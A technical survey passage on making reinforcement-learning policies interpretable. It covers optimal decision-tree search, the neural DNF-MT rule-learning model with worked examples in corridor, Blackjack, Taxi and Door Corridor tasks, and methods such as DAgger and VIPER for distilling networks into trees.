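*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) formulates the search for the best tree of a given depth as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns can only be 0 or 1. A general-purpose solver looks for the solution with the highest total reward. Some unknowns record how often the agent takes each action in each state, and others describe the test at each node of the tree and the action at each leaf. Constraints set an action's frequency to zero wherever the tree selects a different action. The solver keeps improving its best tree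 while lowering an upper limit on the reward any tree of that depth could achieve. When the best tree's reward equals that limit, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal for its depth.

Vos and Verwer tried this method, OMDT, on 13 small tasks with trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1, the trees scored at least 0.92 in eight tasks. In a three-dimensional navigation task, a tree with seven tests did as well as an exact copy of an optimal policy, which needed 68. On a slippery 12-by-12 frozen lake with holes, the best tree found in two hours scored only 0.68, but the solver ran out of time, so a better tree of the same depth may exist.

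On the same lake, a tree trained to imitate the optimal policy scored only 0.19. It used some of its few tests to copy the policy in the right-hand part of the lake, which the optimal agent often visits but the tree never reached. A good small tree may therefore have to take a different route from the best unrestricted policy.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) gives another example, in a fruit-picking task. Storm, a program that computes optimal policies for known tasks, produced a policy that needed a tree of 15 layers. Finding a small tree required both adding predicates such as "this type has the most fruit left" and searching over other policies instead of compressing Storm's. The resulting rule is to pick whichever fruit is most plentiful.

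Andriushchenko and colleagues' program, dtPaynt, searches differently from OMDT. It takes a large set of possible trees and computes the best policy for that set without requiring the policy to fit a tree. If even this policy does no better than the best tree found so far, the program discards the whole set. If some tree in the set can express the policy, that tree becomes the new best. Otherwise, the program splits the set in two and continues. With 20 minutes per run, dtPaynt found trees about as good as OMDT's on the smaller tasks, and OMDT did not beat it on any of the larger ones.

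In one task with about a million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues found an optimal policy that used no tests. It always took the same action, or a random one wherever that action was unavailable. A tree that exactly copied Storm's policy for the same task needed about 393,000 tests, nearly all of which recorded choices that made no difference. But in a maze called maze-7, the best tree that dtPaynt found scored only 0.76, though it was 25 times smaller than an exact copy of Storm's policy for that maze. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the low score to the maze needing a tree deeper than the eight levels they allowed.

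These searches limit a tree's depth but don't necessarily minimize its size. For a model of the FireWire connection protocol, dtPaynt reduced the depth of an optimal tree from 7 to 4, but the number of tests rose from 12 to 14.

On larger tasks, researchers have to give up some of the guarantees. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) alternates between evaluating the current tree and finding the best tree for a one-step improvement. It solves each step exactly, but it is proven to end at the best policy only if trees of the chosen size can express an optimal policy, which is often uncertain. In tests with up to 7,958 states, SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had produced in five minutes. It then beat a full hour of OMDT on five tasks, tied on one and lost on three. *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025)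 builds a large tree with a fast method and uses exact search to shrink parts of it.

A guarantee on performance may be more useful than a guarantee of minimal size. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose how much performance a smaller tree may lose, then checks the finished tree against that limit. In its example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and it slides south on one move in ten. A tree that copies the optimal policy exactly has 33 nodes, counting leaves. Leaving out cells the robot never reaches, along with similar simplifications, reduces this to 21 nodes without any loss of performance. If the robot's chance of success may fall by 0.001, five nodes are enough. The smaller tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down.

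With an allowance of 0.01, a single-node tree, which takes the same action in every state, was good enough for nearly half of Kinská and colleagues' 38 test problems. A small tree's success on such a problem is little evidence that rules can handle harder ones.

All but one of these methods need a complete model of the task, including the probability of every outcome. *In Search of Trees* (2024) presents the exception, a search that only has to run the environment and record the results. It still finds the tree that reaches the goal in the fewest steps, but only for deterministic environments, a given set of starting states and a fixed list of possible tests.

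Trial-and-error learning has no such guarantee, even on tiny problems. Kohler and colleagues tested a method in which a deep agent builds a tree by choosing at each step to test a feature or commit to an answer. The tasks had 16 data points and two features, and a tree of depth 2 could sort every point correctly. Neither PPO nor a related algorithm consistently found the best tree. The task is hard partly because the agent must choose each test knowing only the results of earlier ones, much like the corridor agent that cannot tell its cells apart. The researchers traced the failures mainly to approximation errors in the networks that represented the policy and its expected returns. When they restated these sorting tasks with nothing hidden from the agent, an exact method found the best tree. They have no such restatement for tasks like mazes, where each action changes what the agent faces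 next.

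## Neural DNF-MT: learning logic rules by gradient descent

Nearly all the tree searches in the previous section need a complete model of the task. PPO needs only trial and error, but it learns through small adjustments, which don't suit crisp rules. Neural DNF-MT, the model used for the rule-based Blackjack and Taxi agents in the first section, avoids this problem by starting as a network whose units are only loosely logical. The units become more logical during training, and a separate program then turns them into rules. Baugh and colleagues compared the model with ordinary networks on four kinds of task. On three of them, they also compared it with a Q-table, which stores a predicted return for every action in every state.

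### A unit that can be "and" or "or"

Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, designed the basic unit for a system that learns rules from pictures. Each input x_i lies between −1 (false) and 1 (true), and values in between stand for weaker beliefs. The output is

y = tanh( Σ w_i·x_i + β ), with β = δ·( max|w_i| − Σ|w_i| )

An output above zero counts as true, as in neural DNF-EO, the classifier with the "exactly one" layer. These units have the same form as ordinary ones, except that the weights determine the bias β, which is normally learned separately. The number δ sets the type of unit, with 1 for "and" and −1 for "or".

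Take two predicates, "door ahead" and "door closed", each with a weight of 6. The bias is then 6 − 12 = −6 for an "and" and +6 for an "or". The last two columns give the total before tanh:

| Door ahead | Door closed | Weighted sum | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| true | false | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| false | true | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| false | false | −12 | −18 | −6 |

The signs correspond to the two logical operations. A weight of −6 would stand for "not", and a weight of zero would leave the predicate out.

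The bias sets the threshold for an "and" midway between the weighted sum when all inputs are true and the sum when one is false. With *n* inputs of equal weight *w*, these sums are *nw* and (*n* − 2)*w*, so the bias subtracts (*n* − 1)*w*. During training the weights differ, so Cingillioglu and Russo use the largest one in place of the common *w*. If input *i* alone is false, the total including the bias is max|w| − 2|w_i|. An input can therefore make an "and" false by itself only if its weight is more than half the largest. An input with a smaller weight only lowers the unit's confidence. This lets a condition enter a rule gradually, as gradient descent requires.

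A more familiar way to make logic differentiable is to let truth values run from 0 to 1 and multiply them. Cingillioglu and Russo avoided this because the training signal vanishes as the number of inputs grows. For example, the product of ten inputs of 0.5 is about 0.001, and slightly changing one input barely changes the product.

Their own unit has a similar problem when δ is at full strength. The Blackjack agent has 44 inputs, so with equal weights the bias of an "and" is −43 times the weight. Almost every combination of inputs then gives an output close to "false", where the tanh curve is flat and the gradient is nearly zero. Baugh and colleagues note that the model may learn no rules if training begins with the bias at full strength, so δ starts at 0.1 and rises by 10 percent at a time, reaching full strength after 25 increases.

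### Two readings of the same scores

Like neural DNF-EO, neural DNF-MT has a layer of "and" units, one per clause, followed by a layer of "or" units, here one per action. For Blackjack there are 64 clauses and two actions.

Each "or" unit produces a score d_k, from which the model computes both a probability and a truth value. PPO needs the probability, which neural DNF-EO couldn't supply. Neural DNF-MT applies a softmax to the scores and stretches the result to the range used for truth values:

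mutex-tanh(d)_k = 2·softmax(d)_k − 1

The "MT" in the model's name stands for mutex-tanh, where "mutex" is short for mutual exclusion. Adding one to an action's mutex-tanh output and halving the result gives its softmax probability, so the probabilities always sum to one across actions. The action's truth value is tanh(d_k), which depends only on that action's score, d_k.

The two readings can disagree. Suppose an agent in front of a closed door has these scores:

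| | Forward | Toggle | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Probability | 0.118 | 0.876 | 0.006 |
| Mutex-tanh | −0.763 | 0.751 | −0.988 |
| Tanh | 0.762 | 0.995 | −0.964 |

An agent that samples its actions will usually toggle the door, which is enough for a high return. But the tanh values make both "forward" and "toggle" true, so the underlying formulas are not yet a valid set of rules.

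### Four penalties that make the network more logical

During training, the mutex-tanh probabilities go into PPO's clipped ratio. They also go into its entropy bonus, which rewards the actor for spreading its probabilities while it explores. Baugh and colleagues then add four penalties to the training loss, each multiplied by a small constant:

```
agreement:   −Σ [ p·log(q) + (1 − p)·log(1 − q) ]
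predicates:  average of abs(1 − abs(f))
clauses:     average of abs(1 − abs(c))
weights:     average of abs(w · (6 − abs(w)))
```

For each action, the agreement penalty compares the softmax probability, *p*, with the tanh value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *q*. In the example above, the penalty is about 2.68. Lowering the score for "forward" from 1 to −2 reduces it to 0.17 and leaves "toggle" as the only true action. If the best policy is deterministic, *p* approaches 1 for one action and 0 for the rest, so the penalty pushes the formulas towards making exactly one action true.

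The other three prepare the network for translation into rules. The predicate penalty, which applies only when a network in front of the actor invents the predicates, moves their values *f* towards −1 or 1. The clause penalty does the same for the outputs *c* of the "and" units. The weight penalty is zero when a weight *w* in the "or" layer is 0, 6 or −6. A weight of 6 is large enough because tanh(6) is about 0.99999.

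In practice, the agreement penalty seems to have the most effect. Its constant was 0.001 in every task that Baugh and colleagues trained with PPO. The clause penalty's constant was zero in all of those tasks, and the weight penalty's was zero in all but Blackjack, where it was a millionth. The predicate penalty's constant was 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the one task that used it. Baugh and colleagues credit the predicate, clause and agreement penalties together with making that task's policies readable as logic, but with these settings only the agreement penalty can have had much effect.

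### From weights to a program

Extraction begins with pruning, in which a program tries deleting each connection in turn, starting with those between clauses and actions. For a deterministic policy, it keeps a deletion if the agent still makes the same moves. For a stochastic policy, it keeps a deletion if no action probability in any state shifts by more than 0.001. The program repeats the whole pass until it finds nothing more to delete.

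In the next step, thresholding, the program picks a cut-off, sets every weight of smaller magnitude to zero and turns the rest into 6 or −6 according to their sign. A step function, which outputs exactly −1 or 1, replaces tanh. A second round of pruning then removes weights that thresholding has wrongly amplified.

After that, each unit is exactly a logical rule. If an "and" has *n* conditions and *k* of them fail, its total is

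6(n − 2k) + 6 − 6n = 6(1 − 2k)

which is 6 when no condition fails and −6 or lower otherwise. Baugh and colleagues prove that the translation keeps every truth value and that it works in both directions, so a rule written by hand can also become a set of weights.

The last step depends on whether the policy is deterministic or stochastic. A deterministic policy becomes a program in answer set programming (ASP), a language in which a solver works out which facts follow from a set of rules. In ASP, "not x" holds whenever nothing makes x true. For a stochastic policy, the method thresholds only the "and" layer, because the "or" layer still needs its finely graded weights to compute probabilities. The policy then becomes a program in ProbLog, a logic language with probabilities. The program has one line for each combination of true and false clauses that can occur, and each line gives a probability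 for every action. With *n* clauses there could be up to 2^n lines, though far fewer arise in practice. One Blackjack agent's program had 37 clauses and 201 such lines.

### A corridor where the best policy is partly random

The smallest test is the corridor in which one cell reverses the controls. Here S is the start, G the goal and the star marks the reversing cell:

```
+-----+-----+-----+-----+
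|  S  |  *  |     |  G  |
+-----+-----+-----+-----+
   0     1     2     3
```

Each move carries a penalty of 1, and an episode ends after 50 moves if the agent hasn't reached the goal. When the agent knew its cell number, the Q-table, the ordinary network, the DNF-MT actor and the extracted rules all took the minimum three moves in all 16 runs. They also all found the shortest route in corridors of five and eleven cells.

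The rules for the eleven-cell corridor contain a gap. The agent has to get from cell 7 to cell 3, and the controls are reversed in cells 5 to 8. The extracted program presses right in cells 5, 6 and 7 but left everywhere else, including cell 8. This doesn't affect the best route, which never passes through cell 8. But an agent placed there would press left and move right into cell 9, then press left again and return to cell 8, repeating this until the episode ended. Pruning allows such gaps because it checks only the moves the agent actually makes. The gap would be hard to spot in a network, but anyone who compares these rules with a map can find it.

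The more interesting version hides the cell number and shows the agent only whether there is a wall to its left or right. The starting cell has a wall on the left, so the agent can recognise it and should go right. Cells 1 and 2 look the same. An agent that always goes right in them keeps returning from cell 1 to the start, and one that always goes left moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2, so neither reaches the goal.

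Now suppose that the agent goes left with probability *p* in both cells. If E0, E1 and E2 are the expected numbers of moves still to make from each cell, then

```
E0 = 1 + E1
E1 = 1 + p·E2 + (1 − p)·E0
E2 = 1 + p·E1
```

Solving these gives E1 = 2 / (p(1 − p)) and E0 = E1 + 1. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so the best policy chooses left and right with equal probability in the two cells and takes 9 moves from the start on average. The learned rule, which chooses left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419, would take about 9.2. The program also moves left into the wall in the starting cell 4 percent of the time, which raises the expected total to about 9.3. The average number of moves rises slowly as p moves away from 0.5, then quickly, reaching 23 at p = 0.9.

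In the five-cell corridor, three cells look alike and only the first of them is reversed. The same kind of calculation shows that the best probability of going left is exactly one third, which gives an average of 13.5 moves. The learned rule's probability is nearly perfect at 0.326. Most of its shortfall comes from the starting cell, where it walks into the wall 14 percent of the time. PPO's entropy bonus, which discourages certainty, is a likely reason.

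The average returns for the corridors with a hidden position were:

| Corridor | Q-table | Ordinary network | DNF-MT actor | After extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cells | −30.68 | −9.34 | −9.34 | −9.61 |
| 5 cells | −31.46 | −14.30 | −14.21 | −15.36 |
| 11 cells | −31.24 | −17.63 | −17.43 | −17.36 |

The Q-table does badly because its agent, like DQN, almost always takes the action with the highest prediction, so it cannot mix two actions in the right proportion. The DNF-MT actor performs about as well as the network in all three corridors. After extraction, the policy takes about one more move in the five-cell corridor, a difference well outside the margin of error. The differences in the other two corridors are within about two standard errors and may be due to chance.

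### Blackjack: a small loss before extraction and a larger one after

In Blackjack the agent observes the sum of its cards, the dealer's visible card and whether it holds an ace that can count as 11. It either takes another card or stops. Baugh and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind and evaluated each over a million hands. For the Q-table they used a published one, which also served as the standard for the last column. That column gives the share of states in which an agent's preferred action differs from the table's:

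| Agent | Choice of action | Return per hand | Hands won | Differs from table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-table | highest | −0.050 | 42.94% | |
| Ordinary network | highest | −0.045 | 43.24% | 15.9% |
| Ordinary network | sampled | −0.057 | 42.84% | 15.9% |
| DNF-MT actor | highest | −0.050 | 42.82% | 20.7% |
| DNF-MT actor | sampled | −0.068 | 42.17% | 20.7% |
| After extraction | sampled | −0.099 | 40.79% | 27.9% |

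Before extraction, the DNF-MT actor is slightly worse than the network under both ways of choosing actions. Extraction reduces its wins by another 14 per thousand hands, about twice the gap between the network and the actor when both sample their actions.

A choice can differ from the table's without being a mistake, since the network differs in 16 percent of states and still has the higher return. But extraction raises the share of differing states from 20.7 to 27.9 percent while the return falls, so at least some of the choices that thresholding changed must be bad.

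In the table, both neural agents do better when they always take their preferred action. The extracted rules might too, but Baugh and colleagues report results only for the version that samples its actions. A policy that always takes its preferred action wouldn't need probabilities, so it could be a shorter program.

ProbLog is also slow. It took 2.2 seconds to play a single hand of Blackjack on a laptop processor, compared with about half a millisecond for the DNF-MT actor. In Taxi, it had not finished one episode after 30 minutes. The scores "after extraction" for stochastic policies therefore come from the thresholded network, not the program itself.

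### Taxi: rules by imitation

The Taxi grid has five rows and five columns, and the passenger and the hotel are on two of its four coloured squares. The reward is −1 for each move, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and +20 for a delivery. A return of about 7.9 therefore means roughly a dozen moves before the drop-off.

The agent observes only one number, which encodes the whole situation:

((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination

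Moving one cell down changes this number by 100, and moving one cell to the right changes it by 20. The actor has 500 true-or-false inputs, one per number, of which exactly one is true at any time. There is no predicate for "the passenger is on board" or "the hotel is to the left". A clause can only name a single state or rule out a list of them, for example:

```
NOT state 16 AND NOT state 97 AND NOT state 123
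AND NOT state 136 AND NOT state 479
```

This is one of the short clauses, and others rule out well over a hundred states. The agent can apply what it learns about one state to a similar one only if such lists happen to group them together.

Since PPO had failed to train the DNF-MT actor on Taxi, Baugh and colleagues used distillation, training the actor to reproduce a trained network's probabilities for all six actions. When each agent always took its preferred action, the distilled actor averaged a return of 7.93, compared with 7.87 for the network and 7.91 for a Q-table. When actions were sampled, the actor averaged 7.42 and the network 7.55. The actor therefore performed about as well as the network using 64 clauses with finely graded weights.

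The damage from extraction is easy to miss in the average return. With sampled actions, the thresholded actors averaged 7.60, up slightly from 7.42, but two of the ten sometimes reached the limit of 200 moves. When the thresholded actors always take their preferred action, nothing random breaks them out of a loop, and an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting positions lead to an episode that never reaches the hotel. That is only about 1 percent of the starts, but each failure lowers that episode's return by at least 200 points. If all starts are equally likely, these failures would lower the average return by about 2.3. Never arriving would also matter more to a passenger than one extra turn on the way.

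### Door Corridor: inventing the predicates

In the tasks so far, the designer supplied the predicates. In Door Corridor, the agent has to invent them from what it sees. It starts at A, facing the wall above it, and has to pass three closed doors:

```
# # # # # # #
# A D D D G #
# # # # # # #
```

The shortest solution takes eight moves: turn right, toggle and then go forward, repeat that pair twice more, and go forward once more. The agent can also turn left but never needs to. It observes a three-by-three patch of the grid, with one code for the object in each cell and another for whether a door is open.

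An encoder, a small ordinary network, turns this view into 16 numbers between −1 and 1. The actor and the critic both take these numbers as input, and PPO trains all the parts together. The sign of each number is a predicate, so the encoder learns which distinctions the rules should draw. Converting the actor into rules is delicate because the actor and encoder have to suit each other. Cingillioglu and Russo had already found this problem with pictures. When the predicates were given, the median accuracy of their rules was still 99 percent after thresholding, even for rules with about 50 conditions each. But when the network learned its own predicates from 1,000 pictures, accuracy in one test fell from 99 to 55 percent, barely better than guessing.

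Baugh and colleagues counted an extracted program as valid if it selected exactly one action at every step and reached the goal. Of 32 training runs, 26 produced an actor that could finish the corridor, and 25 of those actors gave valid programs. In the 26th, thresholding made two actions true at once. All 25 programs solved the task in the minimum of eight moves, as the ordinary network did.

Baugh and colleagues report an average return of −8 for the DNF-MT actor, which can't include the six runs that never finished, since they would have lowered it. Across all runs, training and extraction together produced a working program 78 percent of the time. Baugh and colleagues say the extra penalties make training less likely to succeed, but they don't give the same count for the ordinary network. The failed runs matter little to someone who needs only one good program. They can train several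 agents and keep one that works, because it is easy to check whether a program solves this task.

Baugh and colleagues print one of the learned programs, which in plain notation is:

```
turn right: a_5 AND a_8
forward:    a_2
toggle:     a_3
```

They then used an ASP solver to find the shortest definition of each invented predicate in terms of the original view:

```
a_2: there is a wall in the far right corner of the view
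a_3: a closed door is one step ahead
a_5: NOT standing in an open door
     AND NOT closed door one step ahead
a_8: the cell two steps ahead is out of sight
```

The toggle rule is what a person would write. The forward rule is stranger, because a wall in the far corner is not in itself a reason to walk ahead. It works here because a closed door apparently hides the cells behind it, so the agent sees the corner wall only when the way is clear. In a wider room, the agent might never see that wall and so never move. Training in this corridor gave the agent no reason to learn a more general rule.

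Baugh and colleagues call these "a possible set of definitions", and other definitions could fit the same observations. The definitions did not control the agent during the tests. The encoder still turned each view into true-or-false facts, and the program used those facts to choose an action. The tested policy is therefore a set of rules on top of a small network, and anyone who relies on the definitions must assume they match the network in every view the agent encounters.

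### Changing the rules by hand

The translation also works from rules to weights, so someone can edit a program and load it back into the actor. Baugh and colleagues tried this on two altered versions of Door Corridor. In one, the agent has to stop in front of the goal and toggle it, and in the other, it has to step onto the goal and then toggle. The encoder needs no change because the agent's view is the same as before.

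For the version where the agent toggles the goal from in front, the edited program is:

```
turn right: a_5 AND a_8
forward:    a_2 AND NOT a_1
toggle:     a_3
            OR (a_1 AND NOT a_3 AND a_12)
```

The new condition in the forward rule stops the agent before it enters the goal, and the new clause makes it toggle there. In the version where it toggles while standing on the goal, the forward rule can stay as it was:

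```
turn right: a_5 AND a_8 AND a_11
forward:    a_2
toggle:     a_3
            OR (NOT a_2 AND NOT a_3 AND NOT a_11)
```

Here the turning rule also needs a new condition, presumably because an agent on the goal faces a wall, as it did at the start, and would otherwise turn again. Both programs solve their tasks in the fewest possible moves, eight and nine, without further training, and so do the actors that Baugh and colleagues rebuilt from the edited rules. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor finishes neither task.

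The experiment shows that a person can repair these rules, but it doesn't compare rules and networks fairly. The person who edited the rules knew how the task had changed, while the network received no new information. Without the edit, the rules would presumably have failed too, because they send the agent forward where it now has to toggle. A fairer test would compare the time needed to edit the rules with the time needed to retrain the network, but Baugh and colleagues didn't measure either.

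Reading the original program was also not enough to make the edits, because they rely on a_1, a_11 and a_12, which don't appear in it and for which Baugh and colleagues print no definitions. The editor first had to discover that the encoder had predicates that distinguish the goal from other cells. The encoder could have lacked them, since it was trained only to get through doors and never had to treat the goal differently. In that case, no change to the rules would have been enough.

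## Turning a trained network into rules, and what is lost

There are two ways to turn a good network into rules. One is to extract the rules from the weights, as Baugh and colleagues do with neural DNF-MT, but this works only if the network consists of units that resemble logical rules. The other is to distill the network, usually into a decision tree, which works for any network because it doesn't require looking inside. Either way, the result may act differently from the network.

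### Why thresholding made two actions true

Thresholding spoiled one Door Corridor actor by making two of its actions true in the same state. Baugh and colleagues print its weights, which show what went wrong. The actor has four clauses, each with a single condition on an invented predicate. In the state that caused the trouble, their outputs were:

| Clause | Condition | Before thresholding | After |
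|---|---|---|---|
| A | a_7 | 0.995 | 1 |
| B | a_13 | −0.51 | −1 |
| C | NOT a_2 | 0.92 | 1 |
| D | NOT a_9 | −0.78 | −1 |

Every clause that was true stays true, and every clause that was false stays false. The error arises in the next layer, in the "or" unit for action 3 (probably "toggle"). This unit combines clauses B, C and D with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. Its total, including the bias, changes sign:

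```
before:  1.29·(−0.51) + 0.76·0.92 + 4.33·(−0.78) + 2.05 = −1.3
after:   6·(−1) + 6·1 + 6·(−1) + 12 = 6
```

Of the three clauses, only C is true here. A single true clause can make an "or" unit true only if its weight is more than half the largest weight, so C needs a weight above 2.17. Its actual weight is far smaller, so the unit is false until thresholding makes all three weights equal. Action 1 depends only on clause A and is true both before and after thresholding, so the agent ends up with two actions.

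A higher cut-off has side effects because the program applies the same cut-off to both layers of a deterministic policy. A cut-off just above 0.76 would delete the connection from C to action 3, but also the only condition in clause B, which has a weight of 0.56. A cut-off above 1.29 would also delete the connection from B to action 3, along with the only condition in clause D, on which action 3 mostly depends.

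### Splitting one unit into several rules

Thresholding can distort a single clause in the same way. In *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, Baugh and colleagues give the example of an "and" unit with five inputs, weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6, and a bias of −12. Its conditions are NOT a1, NOT a2, NOT a3, a4 and NOT a5. If all five hold, the total is 6, and each condition that fails lowers the total by twice the size of its weight:

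| Conditions that fail | Total | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | true |
| one small | 2 | true |
| two small | −2 | false |
| one large | −6 | false |

The unit is therefore true when both large conditions hold and at least two of the three small ones do. No single "and" clause can express "at least two of three", so an exact translation takes three rules:

```
NOT a1 AND NOT a5 AND NOT a2 AND NOT a3
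NOT a1 AND NOT a5 AND NOT a2 AND a4
NOT a1 AND NOT a5 AND NOT a3 AND a4
```

Thresholding can produce only one rule. A cut-off below 2 keeps all five conditions, so the rule is too strict and misses three of the four input combinations that make the unit true. A cut-off between 2 and 6 keeps only the two conditions with large weights, so the rule is true for four combinations where it should be false. The strict rule is slightly better, with three errors in 32 combinations instead of four. Baugh and colleagues call such units entangled and report that they are common in trained models, even when training penalizes weights other than 0, 6 and −6.

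To fix this, they look for sets of conditions that a rule can leave out. A failed condition lowers the unit's total by twice its weight, so the unit stays true as long as the weights of the failed conditions add up to less than half the largest weight. In the example, half the largest weight is 3, so a rule can leave out any one of the small conditions but not two. Each set that no more conditions can be added to gives one rule, and each rule becomes a new unit with weights of 6 and −6. Baugh and colleagues prove that the new units together agree with the old one for every combination of true and false inputs. However, the search time grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, which could be a problem for clauses as long as the Taxi agent's.

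The tests covered ten classification datasets and used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Thresholding lowered the score by 0.106 on average, and splitting lowered it by 0.016. The difference was largest on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, where thresholding lowered the score by 0.316 and splitting by 0.029. Splitting did worse than thresholding only on Covertype, a dataset about forest vegetation, where it lowered the score by 0.043 and thresholding by 0.036. On Covertype, the model uses a small network to invent its predicates, and the guarantee of agreement no longer covers the whole model.

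The extracted rule sets are also small. On a health survey about diabetes, they averaged about 28 rules with an F1 score of 0.861, while an ordinary decision tree had 31,394 branches and scored 0.871. That tree evidently grew without any size limit, and a much smaller one might have scored nearly as well. On the mushroom data, a method that searches for small trees produced about as many branches as Baugh and colleagues used rules, but it scored 0.893 against their 0.971.

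These are all classification tasks, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of the method on policies. Blackjack would be a natural place to start, because the damage there comes from the "and" layer, which the method repairs. The method would not have helped the Door Corridor actor, because each of its clauses has only one condition, which leaves nothing to split, and the damage is in the "or" layer. Baugh and colleagues tried splitting "or" units too, but this worked worse than thresholding them. The proof requires inputs of exactly 1 or −1, and an "or" unit may rely on values in between. In their example, one clause outputs −0.52 and another 0.54, and the "or" unit is true. If the clauses output −1 and 1 instead, it becomes false.

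The same paper offers a more readable way to invent predicates from numbers such as a position or a speed. For each input *x*, the model learns a few thresholds *t* and computes

p = tanh( (x − t) / T )

The temperature, *T*, falls during training but stays between 1 and 0.1. If *x* is 0.1 above the threshold, *t*, then *p* is about 0.10 when *T* is 1 and 0.76 when *T* is 0.1, so the predicate gradually becomes closer to a yes-or-no test. After training, it means "*x* is greater than *t*". In Door Corridor, by contrast, a solver had to search afterwards for possible meanings of the invented predicates, and such a search can fail. Learned thresholds suit observations that consist of a few meaningful numbers. They would be much less helpful for an Atari screen, where the brightness of one pixel means little by itself.

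### Asking the network about the tree's own mistakes

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, records the states a network visits and the actions it takes, then trains a tree on these examples. When the tree makes a mistake, the agent may reach a state the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to go by and is likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this in 2011 with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

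1. Train a tree on the examples collected so far.
2. Let the tree control the agent, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the network which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the examples and start again.

The tree may play badly in the early rounds, but its bad play produces the examples it was missing.

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally serious. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this with an algorithm called VIPER, which became the standard way to turn a network into a tree. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the network, and let V(s) be the expected return if it follows the network from the start. VIPER draws its training examples with probabilities proportional to a weight, which Milani, Zhang and colleagues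 (2022), in *MAVIPER*, an extension to several agents, write as

weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

Suppose that on open floor the three possible actions lead to expected returns of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.87. The weight is the gap between the best and worst returns, 0.03. Beside a pool of lava the returns might be 0.90, 0.85 and 0, which gives a weight of 0.90. VIPER then samples the lava state 30 times as often when training the tree, so the tree is more likely to include a test for it. After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

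The weight is calculated as if any mistake would be the worst possible one, so it can exaggerate the importance of a state where only one unlikely action is harmful. PPO raises another difficulty because it doesn't learn Q-values. For such networks, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability the network gives each action. The weight then depends on how low a probability the network gives an action, which doesn't necessarily reflect how much reward that action would lose. DAgger's theoretical guarantees also don't extend to decision trees, so VIPER relies on a heuristic and retrains the tree on all the examples in each round.

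VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but Vos and Verwer show that they are not the best trees for their size. As in the frozen lake example, the policy being copied can be a poor one for a small tree to imitate. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) argues more generally that if a tree can't approximate the network well, the tree's policy will perform poorly.

The loss in performance varies between tasks. In experiments for *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER's decision trees matched the PPO networks they imitated at balancing a pole on a cart. In Lunar Lander, where the agent fires one of three engines or none to land a spacecraft, the network averaged a return of 283 and the tree 164. VIPER also lost much of the network's reward in DoorKey, a grid task with a key and a locked door. DiPRL itself avoids both imitation and a final rounding step. It trains a program that starts as a mixture of alternative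 branches and gradually pushes the mixture towards a single branch, so little remains to round off at the end.

DAgger and VIPER also need to query the network throughout training. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) uses a fixed set of recorded episodes instead. Its method, EXPLAIN, rewards the copy for choosing actions with a high advantage and penalizes it for departing from the network's probabilities. Each copy computes one weighted sum of the observations per action, so it is not a rule policy, but the experiments involve unusually many discrete actions.

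In one task, the agent balances a pendulum by choosing among 100 actions, set up so that about four different actions produce each force. Plain imitation penalizes the copy for picking a different action with the same effect. When the researchers added the advantage, the copies had a higher average return and varied less. In a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, with 50 actions, plain imitation was good enough because small errors there do little harm. In a financial trading task, the copy's weights reduced to something close to a rule: buy if the best buying offers are larger than the best selling offers, and otherwise sell. The rule was profitable only without transaction costs.

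### Agreement is not the same as return

Researchers usually measure how well a copy matches a network by its fidelity, the share of states in which the two choose the same action:

fidelity = (number of states with the same action) / (number of states tested)

Fidelity is easy to compute, but it doesn't determine the copy's return. Bastani and colleagues use an exact relation between a copy's mistakes and the return it loses. For an episode of *T* steps,

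lost return = T × average of [ V(s) − Q(s, copy's action) ]

where the average runs over the states that the copy visits. Fidelity counts how often the two policies differ, whereas the lost return depends on what each difference costs. One costly mistake at the edge of the lava can therefore outweigh high fidelity. The term in brackets can also be negative, when the copy happens to choose a better action than the network. If this happens often enough, the copy outperforms the network because it is unfaithful.

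Qian and Zhao (2026) report both cases in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of their copies had a fidelity of 82.9 percent but a low return. In Road Runner, another Atari game, a decision tree agreed with its DQN in only 54.7 percent of states but slightly outperformed it.

### From two actions to eighteen

Qian and Zhao extended SILVER, a method that Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025 for simple tasks with two actions. SILVER uses Shapley values, which divide credit for a decision among the features of a state. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the policy's output when the features are added one at a time, in every possible order. SILVER groups states with similar Shapley values into one cluster per action, finds a state midway between the clusters and uses it to draw a boundary between the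 actions.

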